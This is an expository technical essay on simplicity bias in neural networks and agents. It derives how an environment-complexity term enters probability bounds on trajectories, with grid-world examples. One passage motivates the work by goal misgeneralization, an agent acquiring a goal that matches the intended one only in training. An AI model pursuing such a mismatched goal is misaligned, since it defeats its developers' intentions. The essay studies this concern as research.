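# Simplicity Bias in Agents: When Behavior Depends on the Environment as Well as the Policy

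## Random weights, simple functions and the coding theorem

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a system given random inputs to produce simple outputs far more often than any particular complex output. In neural networks, a well-studied case, random weights (the adjustable numbers that training normally sets) usually produce a function with a short description. Algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in individual objects, gives an upper limit on how probable a complex output can be. Researchers have used this limit to help explain why trained networks do well on data outside their training set. Agents are a harder case because the effects of their actions depend on their environment as well as their weights.

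### Policies, environments and trajectories

In one example, an agent starts in the bottom-left cell of a four-by-four board. It observes which cell it is in and moves up, down, left or right. A move against the edge leaves it in place. Reaching the top-right cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the run.

The *policy* is the function that turns the agent's observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions. On this board, it assigns one of four moves to each of the fifteen cells that don't end the run. There are 4^15 such policies, about a billion, and listing one policy's moves directly takes 30 bits. The *environment* is everything outside the policy that turns actions into new states, observations and rewards. Here it consists of the edges, the movement rule, the reward's location and the starting cell. Running the policy in the environment produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of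 states, observations and actions in one run.

An agent that follows the policy "go right; at the right-hand edge, go up" makes three moves right and three up and collects its reward. The *return* is the total reward of a run, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. At a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward on the sixth move is multiplied by 0.9^5, or about 0.59. If the third cell of the bottom row is blocked, an agent with the same policy pushes against the block forever and its return is zero.

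In most current work, a neural network computes the policy. On the board, the network would take a cell's coordinates as input and output a move. Each setting of the weights determines one policy, and the *parameter-policy map* takes weights to policies. This map does not depend on the board's edges or its blocked cell.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can simulate any other. A string of 64 characters that alternates 0 and 1 has low complexity because the short program "print 01 thirty-two times" outputs it. A string of n zeros needs only about log₂ n bits, enough to state n. A record of 64 coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The digits of π seem patternless, but a short program can print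 as many of them as anyone wants.

Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. Suppose y is a sequence of 64 coin flips and x is the same sequence reversed. Then K(x) is about 64 bits, while K(x|y) is only the few bits needed to say "reverse the input". Both measures apply to anything that can be written as a string, including policies. The right-then-up rule has a short description, while a policy chosen by rolling a four-sided die for each cell usually needs nearly all of its 30 bits.

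No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x, and its value depends on the choice of universal machine. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes K(x) by at most a constant, written O(1), that does not depend on x. Sterkenburg (2026) warns in *Solomonoff induction* that this constant can still be significant. The difference per character shrinks to zero as strings get longer if the two machines are fixed first, but for any given string, one can choose machines that make the difference arbitrarily large. A 30-bit policy is short enough for this to matter.

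### The coding theorem

Suppose that a universal machine receives coin flips as its program. The machines in question accept only *prefix* programs, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. The flips therefore spell out a given program of length l with probability 2^(−l). Let P(x) be the total probability of all programs that output x. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+O(1)).

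Probability falls exponentially as complexity rises. Leaving the constant aside, an output with 20 more bits of complexity is about a million times less likely.

The left-hand inequality holds because the shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) to P(x) by itself. The right-hand one relies on a fact about codes that Bédard (2025) explains in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. A prefix code with word lengths l₁, l₂ and so on exists exactly when the sum of the terms 2^(−l) is at most 1. Probabilities also sum to at most 1, so each outcome x can have a codeword of about −log₂ P(x) bits. A fixed decoder plus this codeword is a program for x, so K(x) exceeds −log₂ P(x) by at most a constant, and rearranging gives the upper bound. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) states the result informally as follows: if many programs produce a string, then a short one does too. *The Algorithmic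 Regulator* (2025) gives the same argument with side information y, which leads to a conditional theorem with K(x|y) in place of K(x).

### A bound for ordinary maps

Few systems in science or engineering are universal computers fed with random programs. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, therefore derived a weaker result for computable maps, those that turn every input into an output without any risk of running for ever. Let f be such a map, let n give the size of its input space (2^n inputs, if the inputs are binary strings of length n), and let P(x) be the share of inputs that produce the output x. Their *conditional bound* is

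P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n)+O(1)).

The proof is a recipe for describing x cheaply to someone who already has f and n.

1. Enumerate all the inputs and apply f to each.
2. List every output together with its probability P(x). The program that does this has a fixed, short length. It may run for an astronomically long time, but Kolmogorov complexity counts only length.
3. Give each output a Shannon–Fano–Elias codeword. Lay the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, so that each output occupies a segment of length P(x). Then write the midpoint of that segment in binary, with just enough digits to stay inside it. This takes about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits.
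4. Name x by its codeword. The fixed program rebuilds the list and looks x up.

K(x|f,n) is thus at most 1 − log₂ P(x) plus a constant, which rearranges to the bound. An output that many inputs share therefore always has a short description relative to the map. With 16 inputs, for example, an output produced by eight of them has probability 1/2 and a two-bit codeword, while an output produced by only one has probability 1/16 and a five-bit codeword.

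That last phrase, "relative to the map", limits the use of the result, since K(x|f,n) may depend on f in complicated ways. To remove f, Dingle and colleagues use a standard inequality: anyone can describe x by first describing f and n and then describing x in terms of them, so K(x) ≤ K(x|f,n) + K(f) + K(n) + O(1). Substituting this into the conditional bound gives

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+K(f)+K(n)+O(1)).

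If the map is simple, K(f) and K(n) are small beside K(x) and drop out. What remains is a *map-free bound*, which depends on the output's own complexity alone. Dingle and colleagues expect it to hold for maps that meet five conditions:

1. Limited map complexity: K(f) + K(n) is much smaller than K(x) for typical outputs.
2. Redundancy: there are many more inputs than outputs, so that probabilities have room to differ.
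3. Many outputs: with only a handful, finite-size effects blur the pattern.
4. Nonlinearity: a linear map shows no bias towards any output.
5. Well-behaved outputs: the map does not mainly produce pseudorandom strings such as the digits of π, which are simple but look complex to any practical measure.

The first condition matters most for agents. A map that violates it can still be strongly biased, but not towards simplicity. The random-matrix map in the same paper is an example.

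Since nobody can compute K(x), applications use an estimate K̃(x) and a formula with two adjustable constants:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x)−b).

The constants a and b depend on the map, not on x. The slope a is roughly log₂ of the number of outputs, divided by the largest estimated complexity among them, and b is about 0 by default. Complexity is usually estimated with the 1976 Lempel–Ziv compression method, which splits a string into phrases, starting a new one whenever the string stops repeating what came earlier. Dingle and colleagues count the phrases reading forwards and backwards, average the two counts and multiply by log₂ of the string's length. The alternating string of 64 characters has three phrases in either direction, so its estimated complexity is 18. For a constant string, they use log₂ of its length, which is 6 for 64 characters.

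This formula is an ansatz (an educated guess at the form of the answer), and the case for it is empirical. One test used RNA folding, which maps a sequence of 55 nucleotides to a pattern of bonds. There are about 1.3 × 10^33 sequences and about 10^13 structures, and fewer than 0.1% of the structures account for half of the sequences. The predicted line, whose slope was calculated from the number of structures, closely followed the upper edge of the data. Similar patterns appeared in a model of circadian rhythms, a financial trading model and a system for drawing plants. *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (2026) reported that, for structures that build themselves out of cubes, the highest probability at each level of complexity falls exponentially as complexity increases. That line was fitted to lie on or above every plotted point, so the result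 supports the exponential shape more than it tests a prediction made in advance.

### Simple outputs can be rare

Levin's theorem bounds an output's probability from above and below. The version for computable maps gives only the upper bound, so probable outputs must be simple, though some simple outputs may be improbable. On a universal machine, the shortest program for x is one of the possible inputs, which guarantees x a minimum probability. There is no such minimum for an ordinary map, and some simple outputs may lie outside its range.

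Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, give the example of two symmetric RNA structures that have the same estimated complexity, 21.4, although one is about 560 times as probable as the other. The rare one contains several isolated bonds, which are hard to form. The paper also shows that such outliers have limited total probability. Outputs whose probability falls Δ bits or more below the conditional bound have a combined probability of at most 2^(−Δ+1+O(1)), or about one in 500 for Δ = 10 if the constant is negligible. Random inputs therefore mostly produce outputs near the bound, even though most of the possible outputs may lie far below it.

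*Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (Alaskandarani and Dingle, 2022) tests how well complexity alone predicts which of two outputs is more probable. When random inputs generated the pairs, the predictions were right 78% to 82% of the time across four maps, compared with 50% for chance. When the pairs were drawn uniformly from the set of outputs, accuracy fell to 63% for a finite state transducer, a very limited kind of computer and the only one of the four maps that was sampled thoroughly. Simple outputs with low probability appeared in essentially every map examined, and the paper recommends assuming by default that a map has them.

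A practical estimate can also err in the opposite direction. Dingle, Batlle and Owhadi (2022) point out in *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* that most compression programs would score a simple pattern as complex if it were encrypted, even though its original form would still have a short description.

### The evidence from classifiers

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied the bound to neural networks. Their parameter-function map takes a network's weights to the function the network computes. They argue that it meets all five conditions. In particular, the map is simple because a program can compute it just by reading the weights, placing them in the architecture and evaluating the network on every possible input. For reasonable architectures,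 that program's length grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs n, while a typical Boolean function of n inputs takes 2^n bits to write down.

The main experiment by Valle Pérez and colleagues used a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven inputs allow 128 input patterns, and therefore 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. If all functions were equally likely, a sample of 100 million random networks would almost certainly contain no repeats. Some functions appeared many times, however, and all the frequent ones had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. From how the frequencies declined, they estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference. Other measures of complexity, such as the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function,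 also correlated with probability, which partly answers the concern that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of measure.

A more realistic experiment used a four-layer convolutional network and 1,000 photographs from the CIFAR10 collection. Among the labellings that random weights produced, simpler ones were again more probable. This evidence is weaker because it rests on 250 samples, an approximation to the probabilities, and a complexity measure that estimates how densely the network's decision boundaries are packed.

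In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether simplicity bias is the reason networks generalize, that is, perform well on new data, by varying the strength of the bias. In networks with tanh activation functions, drawing the weights from a wider distribution pushes the network towards chaotic behavior and weakens its simplicity bias. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 input patterns and tested them on the rest. The weakly biased networks made far more errors on simple target functions, but both kinds did poorly on very complex ones. Networks trained on the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10 also lost accuracy as the bias weakened.

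The explanation is that the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so complex functions can dominate as a class even though each one is unlikely. In the strongly biased networks, the probability of a single function falls as about 2^(−K). The two exponentials cancel, so random weights give every level of complexity a roughly equal chance. In the most weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this was too little to offset the growth in the number of functions, and random weights nearly always gave a complex one.

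These results concern random weights, but networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error. Applying the results to trained networks assumes that gradient descent finds each function about as often as random draws would among the networks that fit the training data. Mingard and colleagues found close agreement on their small system. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found a gap that depends on the amount of data. They estimated how well a typical network with random two-valued weights performs, given that it fits every training example. With 30 handwritten digits to learn from, such a network in their basic design classified 28.5% of test images correctly, against 58.7% after gradient descent. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap generally narrowed with more data across three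 designs and two datasets, which may reconcile earlier experiments that seemed to conflict. This evidence suggests that architecture accounts for much of the success, but that training adds its own bias, especially when data are scarce.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents the common practice of keeping weights small as a strong prior for algorithmic simplicity, which would place a similar bias in the training objective itself. A strong bias can also prevent learning. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a result that the extreme simplicity bias of Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, makes it possible to construct noisy datasets from which they fail to learn.

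### Why the argument reaches agents

The experiments above concern functions that label inputs. The argument seems to extend to agents, because a policy is also a function and a network with random weights should tend to compute a simple one for the same reasons. People concerned with AI safety also want to know which goal an agent will acquire. Many different policies can earn the same return in training, and some of them may pursue a goal that matches the intended one only in training (a failure known as goal misgeneralization). If training favors simple goals as random weights favor simple functions, they could hope to predict an agent's goal before it meets a new situation.

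A goal, however, concerns where an agent steers the world. On the four-by-four board, a single blocked cell determined whether the agent reached the corner, even though the policy stayed the same. The relevant output is therefore the trajectory, and the map from weights to trajectory includes the environment. Dingle and colleagues require the whole map to be simple. From that condition, we can infer that the bound on trajectories must include a term for the environment's complexity, which the bound on classifiers does not have.

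## The map from weights to trajectories, and where the environment enters the bound

The *closed-loop map* takes a network's weights to the trajectory its policy produces in a given environment. Building this map one step at a time and using it as f in the conditional bound shows where the bound depends on the environment's complexity.

### Building the closed-loop map

1. The weights determine a policy. This step is the parameter-policy map.
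2. The environment supplies a starting state and a first observation.
3. The policy turns the observation into an action.
4. The environment turns the action into a new state, a new observation and a reward.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the run ends. The record of the run is the trajectory.

An agent's actions affect what it observes next. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, changing a policy's weights therefore changes the data the agent later collects. A classifier, by contrast, receives the same test images regardless of its earlier answers.

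When chance plays a part, each step contributes a factor to the trajectory's probability. Let τ be the trajectory, θ the weights, s₀, s₁ and so on the states, and a₀, a₁ and so on the actions. If the agent observes the state directly, then

p(τ|θ) = p(s₀) × π_θ(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π_θ(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

The π factors are the policy's probabilities of choosing each action. The p factors belong to the environment: they give the probability of the starting state, and then the probability that each action leads to the next state. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, start from the same product and draw the weights at random, which is the situation the bound describes. Averaging over random weights doesn't affect the environment's factors, because they do not contain θ:

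P(τ) = [p(s₀) × p(s₁|s₀,a₀) × …] × average over θ of [π_θ(a₀|s₀) × π_θ(a₁|s₁) × …]

In a deterministic environment, every factor in the first bracket is 1 for any possible trajectory. P(τ) is then the average probability that a random policy takes the recorded actions in the recorded states. The environment still affects the bound, because the bound compares P(τ) with the complexity of τ, and τ contains states that the environment produced. A simple policy can have a high probability and still produce a trajectory that takes many bits to describe.

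### Deriving the environment term

Let F be the closed-loop map for an environment E. Suppose that the policy is deterministic and that all the chance events in E happen before the run, so that each setting of the weights leads to exactly one trajectory. If every run stops after a set number of steps, F is a computable map and the conditional bound applies to it:

P(τ) ≤ 2^(−K(τ|F,n)+O(1)).

Here n is the size of the weight space in bits. The proof carries over unchanged.

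The next step is to remove F from the exponent with the inequality that Dingle and colleagues use for any map, K(τ) ≤ K(τ|F,n) + K(F) + K(n) + O(1). The result is

P(τ) ≤ 2^(−K(τ)+K(F)+K(n)+O(1)).

A program for F needs three parts: a description of the network's architecture, a simulator of the environment, and a short loop that passes observations and actions between them. If the rule for ending a run counts as part of the environment, K(F) is at most K(architecture) + K(E) + O(1). Therefore

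P(τ) ≤ 2^(−K(τ)+K(architecture)+K(E)+K(n)+O(1)).

K(E) is the *environment term*. Valle Pérez and colleagues did not need one because their program evaluates the network on every possible input, and a simple counter can generate all of those inputs. A program for the closed-loop map must also determine which inputs the agent will receive and in what order, and it needs a description of the environment to do so.

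The environment adds at most K(E) to K(F). Suppose a building contains a library behind a door that no policy can open. A full description of the building includes every page of every book, but a program for F can leave the library out because no setting of the weights produces a trajectory that depends on it.

The environment term is an inference from the condition of Dingle and colleagues that the map must be simple. An older theorem by Levin leads to the same term. As *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) presents it, any probability distribution P that a program can compute satisfies

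P(x) ≤ 2^(K(P)−K(x)+O(1)),

where K(P) is the length of the shortest program for the distribution. To compute the distribution of trajectories under random weights, a program generally needs to know how the environment responds to actions, so K(P) includes the environment too. This route doesn't require the chance events to happen before the run, so it also covers random environments and policies.

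### Why a shared term can change the ranking

K(E) is the same for every trajectory in a given environment. The practical version of the bound, 2^(−aK̃(x)−b), already contains a constant b that researchers can fit to data. If the environment only changed b, it would raise the limit for every trajectory by the same factor, and simpler trajectories would still have higher limits.

But K(E) is the largest allowance any trajectory could need, and most need less. Because K(E) is the same for every trajectory, we can't use it to tell which of two trajectories needs the smaller allowance.

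The allowance that a particular trajectory needs is

I(F:τ) = K(τ) − K(τ|F),

the number of bits that knowing the map saves in describing τ. (This leaves out n, which costs only about log₂ n bits to state.) The saving can't be less than zero by more than a constant, because a program is free to ignore extra input. By the inequality that removed F from the exponent, it can't be greater than K(F) by more than a constant either.

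Up to logarithmic terms, knowing τ saves as many bits in describing F as knowing F saves in describing τ, so the saving is the information that the two share. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) explains that the logarithmic terms shrink to a constant if the known object is given as its shortest program. The architecture is usually simple, so most of the information a trajectory shares with F is about the environment. The slack is therefore roughly how much of the environment someone could reconstruct from the trajectory, and it can range from zero to about K(E).

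Suppose the map F takes 60 bits to describe. Trajectory A takes 100 bits on its own and shares all 60 with the map. Trajectory B takes 70 bits and shares none. The conditional bound limits A's probability to about 2^(−40) and B's to about 2^(−70). A is 30 bits more complex than B, yet its limit is about a billion times higher. Random inputs mostly produce outputs whose probabilities are near the conditional bound, so this reversal can affect which trajectories occur.

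Two experiments by Dingle and colleagues illustrate the effect of the map's complexity. One used a model of circadian rhythms that takes 15 randomly chosen parameters, runs nine differential equations and records whether a chemical's concentration rises or falls at each of 50 time points. The output is a path through time, as it is for an agent. The equations stay the same whatever the parameters. The probability of a path fell steeply as its complexity rose, so a map that includes dynamics can still show simplicity bias.

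The other experiment used the random-matrix map, which multiplies a string of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 matrix of random entries, each +1 or −1, and records whether each of the 32 results is negative. Describing the matrix takes about 1,024 bits, far more than the 32 bits of any output. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, so the bias was strong, but an output's probability had no correlation with its complexity. Dingle and colleagues then built simpler matrices by writing one row and shifting it by one place on each new line. Across 25,000 of these, simplicity bias appeared only when the first row was very simple. They add that a general theory of when simplicity bias appears as maps become simpler is still needed. Multiplying by a matrix is different from acting in an environment, so these results support the inference about agents only by analogy.

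### A worked example: walls on a grid

An agent moves on a large grid and observes one bit, which indicates whether the way to the right is free. It can move up, down, left or right. A policy is a table with two entries, one move for "free" and one for "blocked", so there are 4 × 4 = 16 policies. Four bits of weights are enough to specify one, and random weights make all 16 equally likely.

Each cell has a wall on its right-hand side with probability 0.3, independently of the others. Nothing ever blocks a move down. The walls stay where they are from one run to the next, so they are part of E. (Redrawing them for each run would introduce noise and change the calculation.)

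Consider the policy "go right if free, otherwise down". In a typical run of 20 steps, the agent finds the way free 14 times and blocked six times, and its path is an irregular staircase. The best code for such a sequence uses log₂(1/0.7), or about 0.51 bits, for each move right and log₂(1/0.3), or about 1.74 bits, for each move down. The total is

14 × 0.51 + 6 × 1.74 ≈ 17.6 bits.

A theorem in *Algorithmic information theory* bounds the average Kolmogorov complexity of strings from a computable random source. The average is at least the source's entropy, which here is 17.6 bits, and exceeds it by at most the complexity of the source plus a constant. Some wall layouts happen to be regular and give simpler paths, but they are rare.

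A bound that ignores the environment therefore suggests that random weights produce this path with a probability of at most 2^(−17.6), or about one in 200,000. The actual probability is 1/16, more than 12,000 times that limit. Exactly one of the 16 tables produces the path, because the run includes both observations and so fixes both entries of the table.

The unknown constants in the theory can't account for the error, because the error grows with the length of the run and the constants don't. In a run of 200 steps, the trajectory takes about 176 bits to describe, so the suggested bound falls to 2^(−176), while the actual probability is still 1/16.

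The conditional bound still holds. Given the map, including the walls, the four bits that pick out the table are enough to reconstruct the whole path, so K(τ|F,n) is at most 4 plus a constant. The path's probability of 2^(−4) is therefore consistent with the bound of 2^(−K(τ|F,n)+O(1)). On these figures, the path shares 17.6 − 4 = 13.6 bits with the map. The constants could change that number by several bits in such a small example, but the same calculation over 200 steps gives about 172 shared bits.

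Adding the full environment term makes the map-free bound correct again, but much looser. Depending on the layout, an agent that follows this rule for 20 steps could look to the right from any of 210 cells. Describing the walls of those cells alone takes about 185 bits. The exponent becomes −17.6 + 185, which puts the bound far above 1, so it rules nothing out. The path shares only a small part of those 185 bits because the agent passes through only 20 of the 210 cells.

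The example also shows that a simpler sequence can be less likely than a more complex one. The sequence "right, down", repeated for 20 moves, has a much shorter description than the staircase, but no table produces it unless the walls alternate in the same way, so its probability is almost always zero. Simple sequences are still common in this world, since most of the other tables soon leave the agent pushing against a wall or moving back and forth. But the example contradicts the prediction that any particular complex path must be rare.

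### Simon's ant

Herbert Simon made a similar point without the mathematics. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he describes an ant walking home across a beach. It angles up a small dune, detours around a pebble and deals with each obstacle as it reaches it. Its path, drawn on paper, is irregular and hard to describe. Simon attributes this to "a complexity in the surface of the beach" and suggests that the ant itself, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple.

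K(path) is high and K(path|beach) is low. Simon imagines showing the unlabelled sketch to a friend, who might take it for the track of a skier, a sailing boat beating upwind or a student's search for a proof. The friend cannot tell from the drawing alone how much of its shape comes from the traveller and how much from the ground, and K(path) does not separate the two either. Simon adds that another small creature with the same home might follow a very similar path. A complicated path can therefore be probable if many different creatures would take it.

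Simon calls his claim an empirical hypothesis. The test is whether a few simple properties, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle, are enough to account for what the ant does. The wall-following agent passes this test by construction, but a real ant might not.

He extends the hypothesis to people more cautiously, limiting it to thinking and treating the contents of a person's memory as part of the environment the person adapts to. In formal terms, moving a store of information from the policy to the environment makes the policy simpler and increases K(E) by a similar amount, while the trajectory stays the same. Whether a complicated trajectory came from a simple agent therefore depends partly on where one draws the boundary between agent and environment.

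*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) separates the same quantities for artificial agents. In one example, an environment outputs a stream of incompressible bits and gives the best reward for copying each one. The sequence of correct actions is then as complex as the stream, although the policy is just "copy the input". Almost all of the complexity in the actions is shared with the environment.

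He also proves that, in a deterministic environment, the simplest action sequence that earns the highest possible reward over t steps has complexity at most that of the environment, plus K(t) and a constant. The proof describes a program that simulates the environment, tries every possible action sequence and keeps the best. A simple environment therefore can't require complex actions. No limit holds in the other direction, because a complex environment may still have a simple solution.

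Hernández-Orallo concludes from such cases that the complexity of policies measures a task's difficulty better than the complexity of action sequences does. He adds that two agents can perform the same actions even if one has a much more complex policy. In the copying task, for example, a second agent could ignore its observations and read the correct answers from a long stored list. A trajectory's complexity is therefore an unreliable guide to the complexity of the policy that produced it, which can be far simpler than the trajectory, as in the staircase, or far more complex.

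Simon's ant, unlike an agent with random weights, is adapted to its surroundings. Random weights contain no information about the environment except by coincidence, so almost all the information that the trajectory shares with the environment enters during the run. A policy chosen for its performance can contain such information from the start. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an observer who starts with no knowledge of the environment, represented by a uniform prior. For a very broad class of rewards, learning that a particular deterministic policy is optimal gives the observer exactly n log m bits about the environment, where m is the number of actions and n is the number of situations where the agent must choose one. On the four-by-four board, with four moves and 15 cells, that would be 30 bits. The result uses Shannon's measure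 of information, which averages over possible environments. The paper leaves open the version for Kolmogorov complexity.

### Choosing what to score

A trajectory contains states, observations, actions and rewards, and a researcher can apply the bound to all of them or only some. This choice affects how much of the environment the output includes.

On the grid, the policy "always down" produces the same 20 moves wherever the walls are. Scored by its moves or its positions, the run is very simple and shares almost no information with the environment. But at each step the agent also observes whether the way to the right is free. Including those 20 observations raises the run's complexity to about 17.6 bits, the same as for the staircase, even though the agent never reacted to them. For the staircase, including the observations hardly changes the complexity, because they can already be inferred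 from the moves.

The table compares several outputs for a typical layout of walls. Costs are approximate and leave out constants.

| Output | Bits without the walls | Bits given the walls | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves of "right if free, otherwise down" | 17.6 | 4 | 1/16 |
| Moves of "always down" | a few | a few | 1/16 |
| Moves and observations of "always down" | 17.6 | 4 | 1/16 |
| Right and down in strict alternation | a few | a few | 0 |
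| Final cell of "right if free, otherwise down" | under 5 | at most 4 | at least 1/16 |

Without the walls, three of these outputs have the same probability but very different complexities. The alternating sequence is another simple output that is rare.

The last row is a coarse outcome, a summary that discards most of the trajectory. The number of moves to the right, from 0 to 20, determines where the staircase ends, and it takes less than five bits to state. The bound of about 2^(−5) is close enough to the actual probability that a small constant covers the difference. The environment term almost disappears because an output this short can hold little information about the walls.

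*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states an algorithmic version of the data processing inequality, under which a fixed computation on an object cannot increase the information the object shares with something else. A summary of a trajectory therefore shares no more information with the environment than the whole trajectory does, apart from a constant for the summarizing rule. Coarser scoring can reduce the slack in the bound but can't increase it by more than that constant.

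The bound predicts less when there are only a few possible outcomes, because they all have low complexity and therefore similar limits. The most common coarse outcome in reinforcement learning is the return. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) sampled the closed-loop map from random weights to returns in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*. They generated 10,000 small networks for each of several designs and ran each network, untrained, for 20 episodes in five standard control tasks.

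In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, more than 3% of the simplest networks averaged above 195 out of 200, which counts as solving the task. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, at least 99.9% of the networks with bias inputs (adjustable constants added at each unit) averaged −200, the lowest possible score. Since 200 and −200 are almost equally simple, the complexity of a score can't explain why a perfect score is fairly common in CartPole while the lowest score is nearly universal in MountainCar. Across the five tasks, changing the environment affected the distribution of scores much more than changing the architecture did.

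Oller and colleagues use these distributions to measure how difficult an environment is. Furuta and colleagues do the same with a single number, the mutual information between the random weights and the return. It is high when different weights lead to different returns and each setting of the weights gives a consistent return. They also define a variant that replaces the return with whether the run was optimal. Across standard benchmarks, the two measures, and especially the variant, matched the performance of trained agents more closely than a range of alternatives did. Neither measure requires training, so what they measure comes from the environment, the architecture and the distribution of the weights.

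## Environments in which the bound predicts nothing

The environment term raises the map-free bound by up to K(E) bits. For a trajectory that takes no more bits than that to describe, the bound permits every probability up to 1. It is then *vacuous*, because it rules nothing out. In full, the bound is vacuous for a trajectory τ when

K(τ) ≤ K(E) + K(architecture) + K(n) + O(1).

The last three terms are usually small, so the test mostly compares the trajectory's complexity with the environment's. If the environment takes 500 bits to describe, the bound allows a 400-bit trajectory to have any probability, but a 530-bit trajectory can have a probability of at most about 2^(−30).

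When the bound is vacuous, this argument gives no reason to expect simplicity bias, though the bias may still be present. An environment that passes the test can still violate one of the bound's other conditions.

No one can compute K(E), but the compressed size of a simulator's code and data is an upper limit on it. For a lower limit, *The Algorithmic Regulator* uses a run in which the controller does nothing. Anyone who has the environment can compute the record of that run, so K(E) is at least the complexity of the record, minus a constant. Compression programs can overestimate that complexity, so the lower limit is most reliable when we know how the environment's detail arose, for example if someone placed walls by flipping coins.

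### Environments with a lot of arbitrary detail

In a maze of 100 by 100 cells where each cell has a wall on its right with probability 0.3, describing the walls takes about 8,800 bits. An agent with four possible moves produces at most two bits per step, so every run shorter than about 4,400 steps meets the vacuity test, whatever the agent does. Street maps and customer databases also contain facts that no short rule generates.

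The closest experimental parallel is the random-matrix map of Dingle and colleagues. In a sample of a billion of its roughly four billion inputs, the map showed a strong bias that was unrelated to complexity. Each output bit depends on its own row of the matrix, so a map with n output bits contains n² random entries, and every output meets the test by a wide margin.

They built 25,000 circulant matrices, each by shifting a single row of 20 entries. For each matrix, they divided the average complexity of all the distinct outputs by the average complexity of the outputs that random inputs produced. A ratio well above 1 means that random inputs favor simple outputs, and only matrices with very simple rows had such a ratio. A row of 20 arbitrary entries contains only about 20 bits, roughly as many as an output, yet this was enough to remove the bias. The vacuity test gives about the same threshold.

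The circadian-rhythm model in the same paper kept its bias. Each of its 15 parameters could take eight values, giving about 3 × 10^13 combinations, and the researchers sampled a million of them. Half of the inputs produced only about 2% of the outputs. The slope of the bound, calculated from the number of outputs and their greatest complexity, fitted well, and most sampled outputs were within one or two orders of magnitude of the bound. The model's equations are fixed, whereas the random matrix grows faster than its output. An agent's environment resembles the circadian model if a few fixed rules generate everything that happens in it.

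Intricate rules don't always destroy the bias either. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues, 2025) studied a detailed model of how seals' teeth grow, which combines genes, cells and mechanical forces. Random parameters produced simple teeth far more often than complex ones. The paper attributes the difference from the matrix map to structure, since the tooth model's parts interact according to biomechanical rules while every interaction in the matrix is random. This suggests that arbitrary detail threatens the bound more than complicated mechanisms do.

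### Why longer runs don't help

A longer run might seem to solve the problem, since the record keeps growing while the environment stays the same size. In a deterministic environment, however, anyone can reconstruct the whole run from the policy π, the environment and the number of steps T:

K(τ) ≤ K(π) + K(E) + O(log T).

*The Algorithmic Regulator* proves a version of this for a controller coupled to a world over a run of fixed length. Its limit is lower by the amount of information the controller and the world share.

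Substituting the inequality into the bound cancels K(E), so the exponent −K(τ) + K(E) can't fall below about −K(π) − log₂ T. The terms for the architecture and n only raise it. Suppose the policy takes 50 bits to describe and the environment takes 10,000. After 1,000 steps, the bound on the trajectory's probability is no lower than about 2^(−60). After a million steps, it is no lower than about 2^(−70), so making the trajectory a thousand times longer reduces this lower limit by only about ten bits.

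The policy's complexity alone would give a limit of about 2^(−50). Scoring the trajectory can therefore improve on scoring the policy by at most a factor of roughly T, and it is much worse in an environment that meets the vacuity test.

In some environments, the agent keeps reaching new detail, so longer runs widen the gap between the bits needed to describe its path and the bits needed to describe what it could have met. On the grid with random walls, describing the staircase path takes ten times as many bits after 200 steps as after 20. Describing the walls the agent could have met takes almost a hundred times as many, about 17,700 bits instead of 185, because the number of cells within reach grows with the square of the number of steps.

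### Level generators and noise

Many games build their levels with a procedural level generator, a program that can be simple even if each level is complex. A program that puts a wall beside each of 10,000 cells with probability 0.3 is only a few lines long, but a typical maze it generates takes about 8,800 bits to describe.

A set can have a short description even when most of its members do not. For example, "all strings of 100 bits" describes a set whose members mostly need about 100 bits each. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) applies this reasoning to a simulated cup of coffee with a simple starting state and a simple random rule. The set of outputs about as probable as the observed one takes only O(log n) bits to describe. Almost all of the observed output's complexity is the information needed to specify which member of the set occurred.

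The size of an agent's environment term depends on when the generator runs. If every network faces the same level, that level is part of E, and K(E) is about 8,800 bits. If the generator draws a new level for each run, only the generator needs to be described, so the environment term is small. The bound is then no longer vacuous, but it mostly limits the probability of particular levels.

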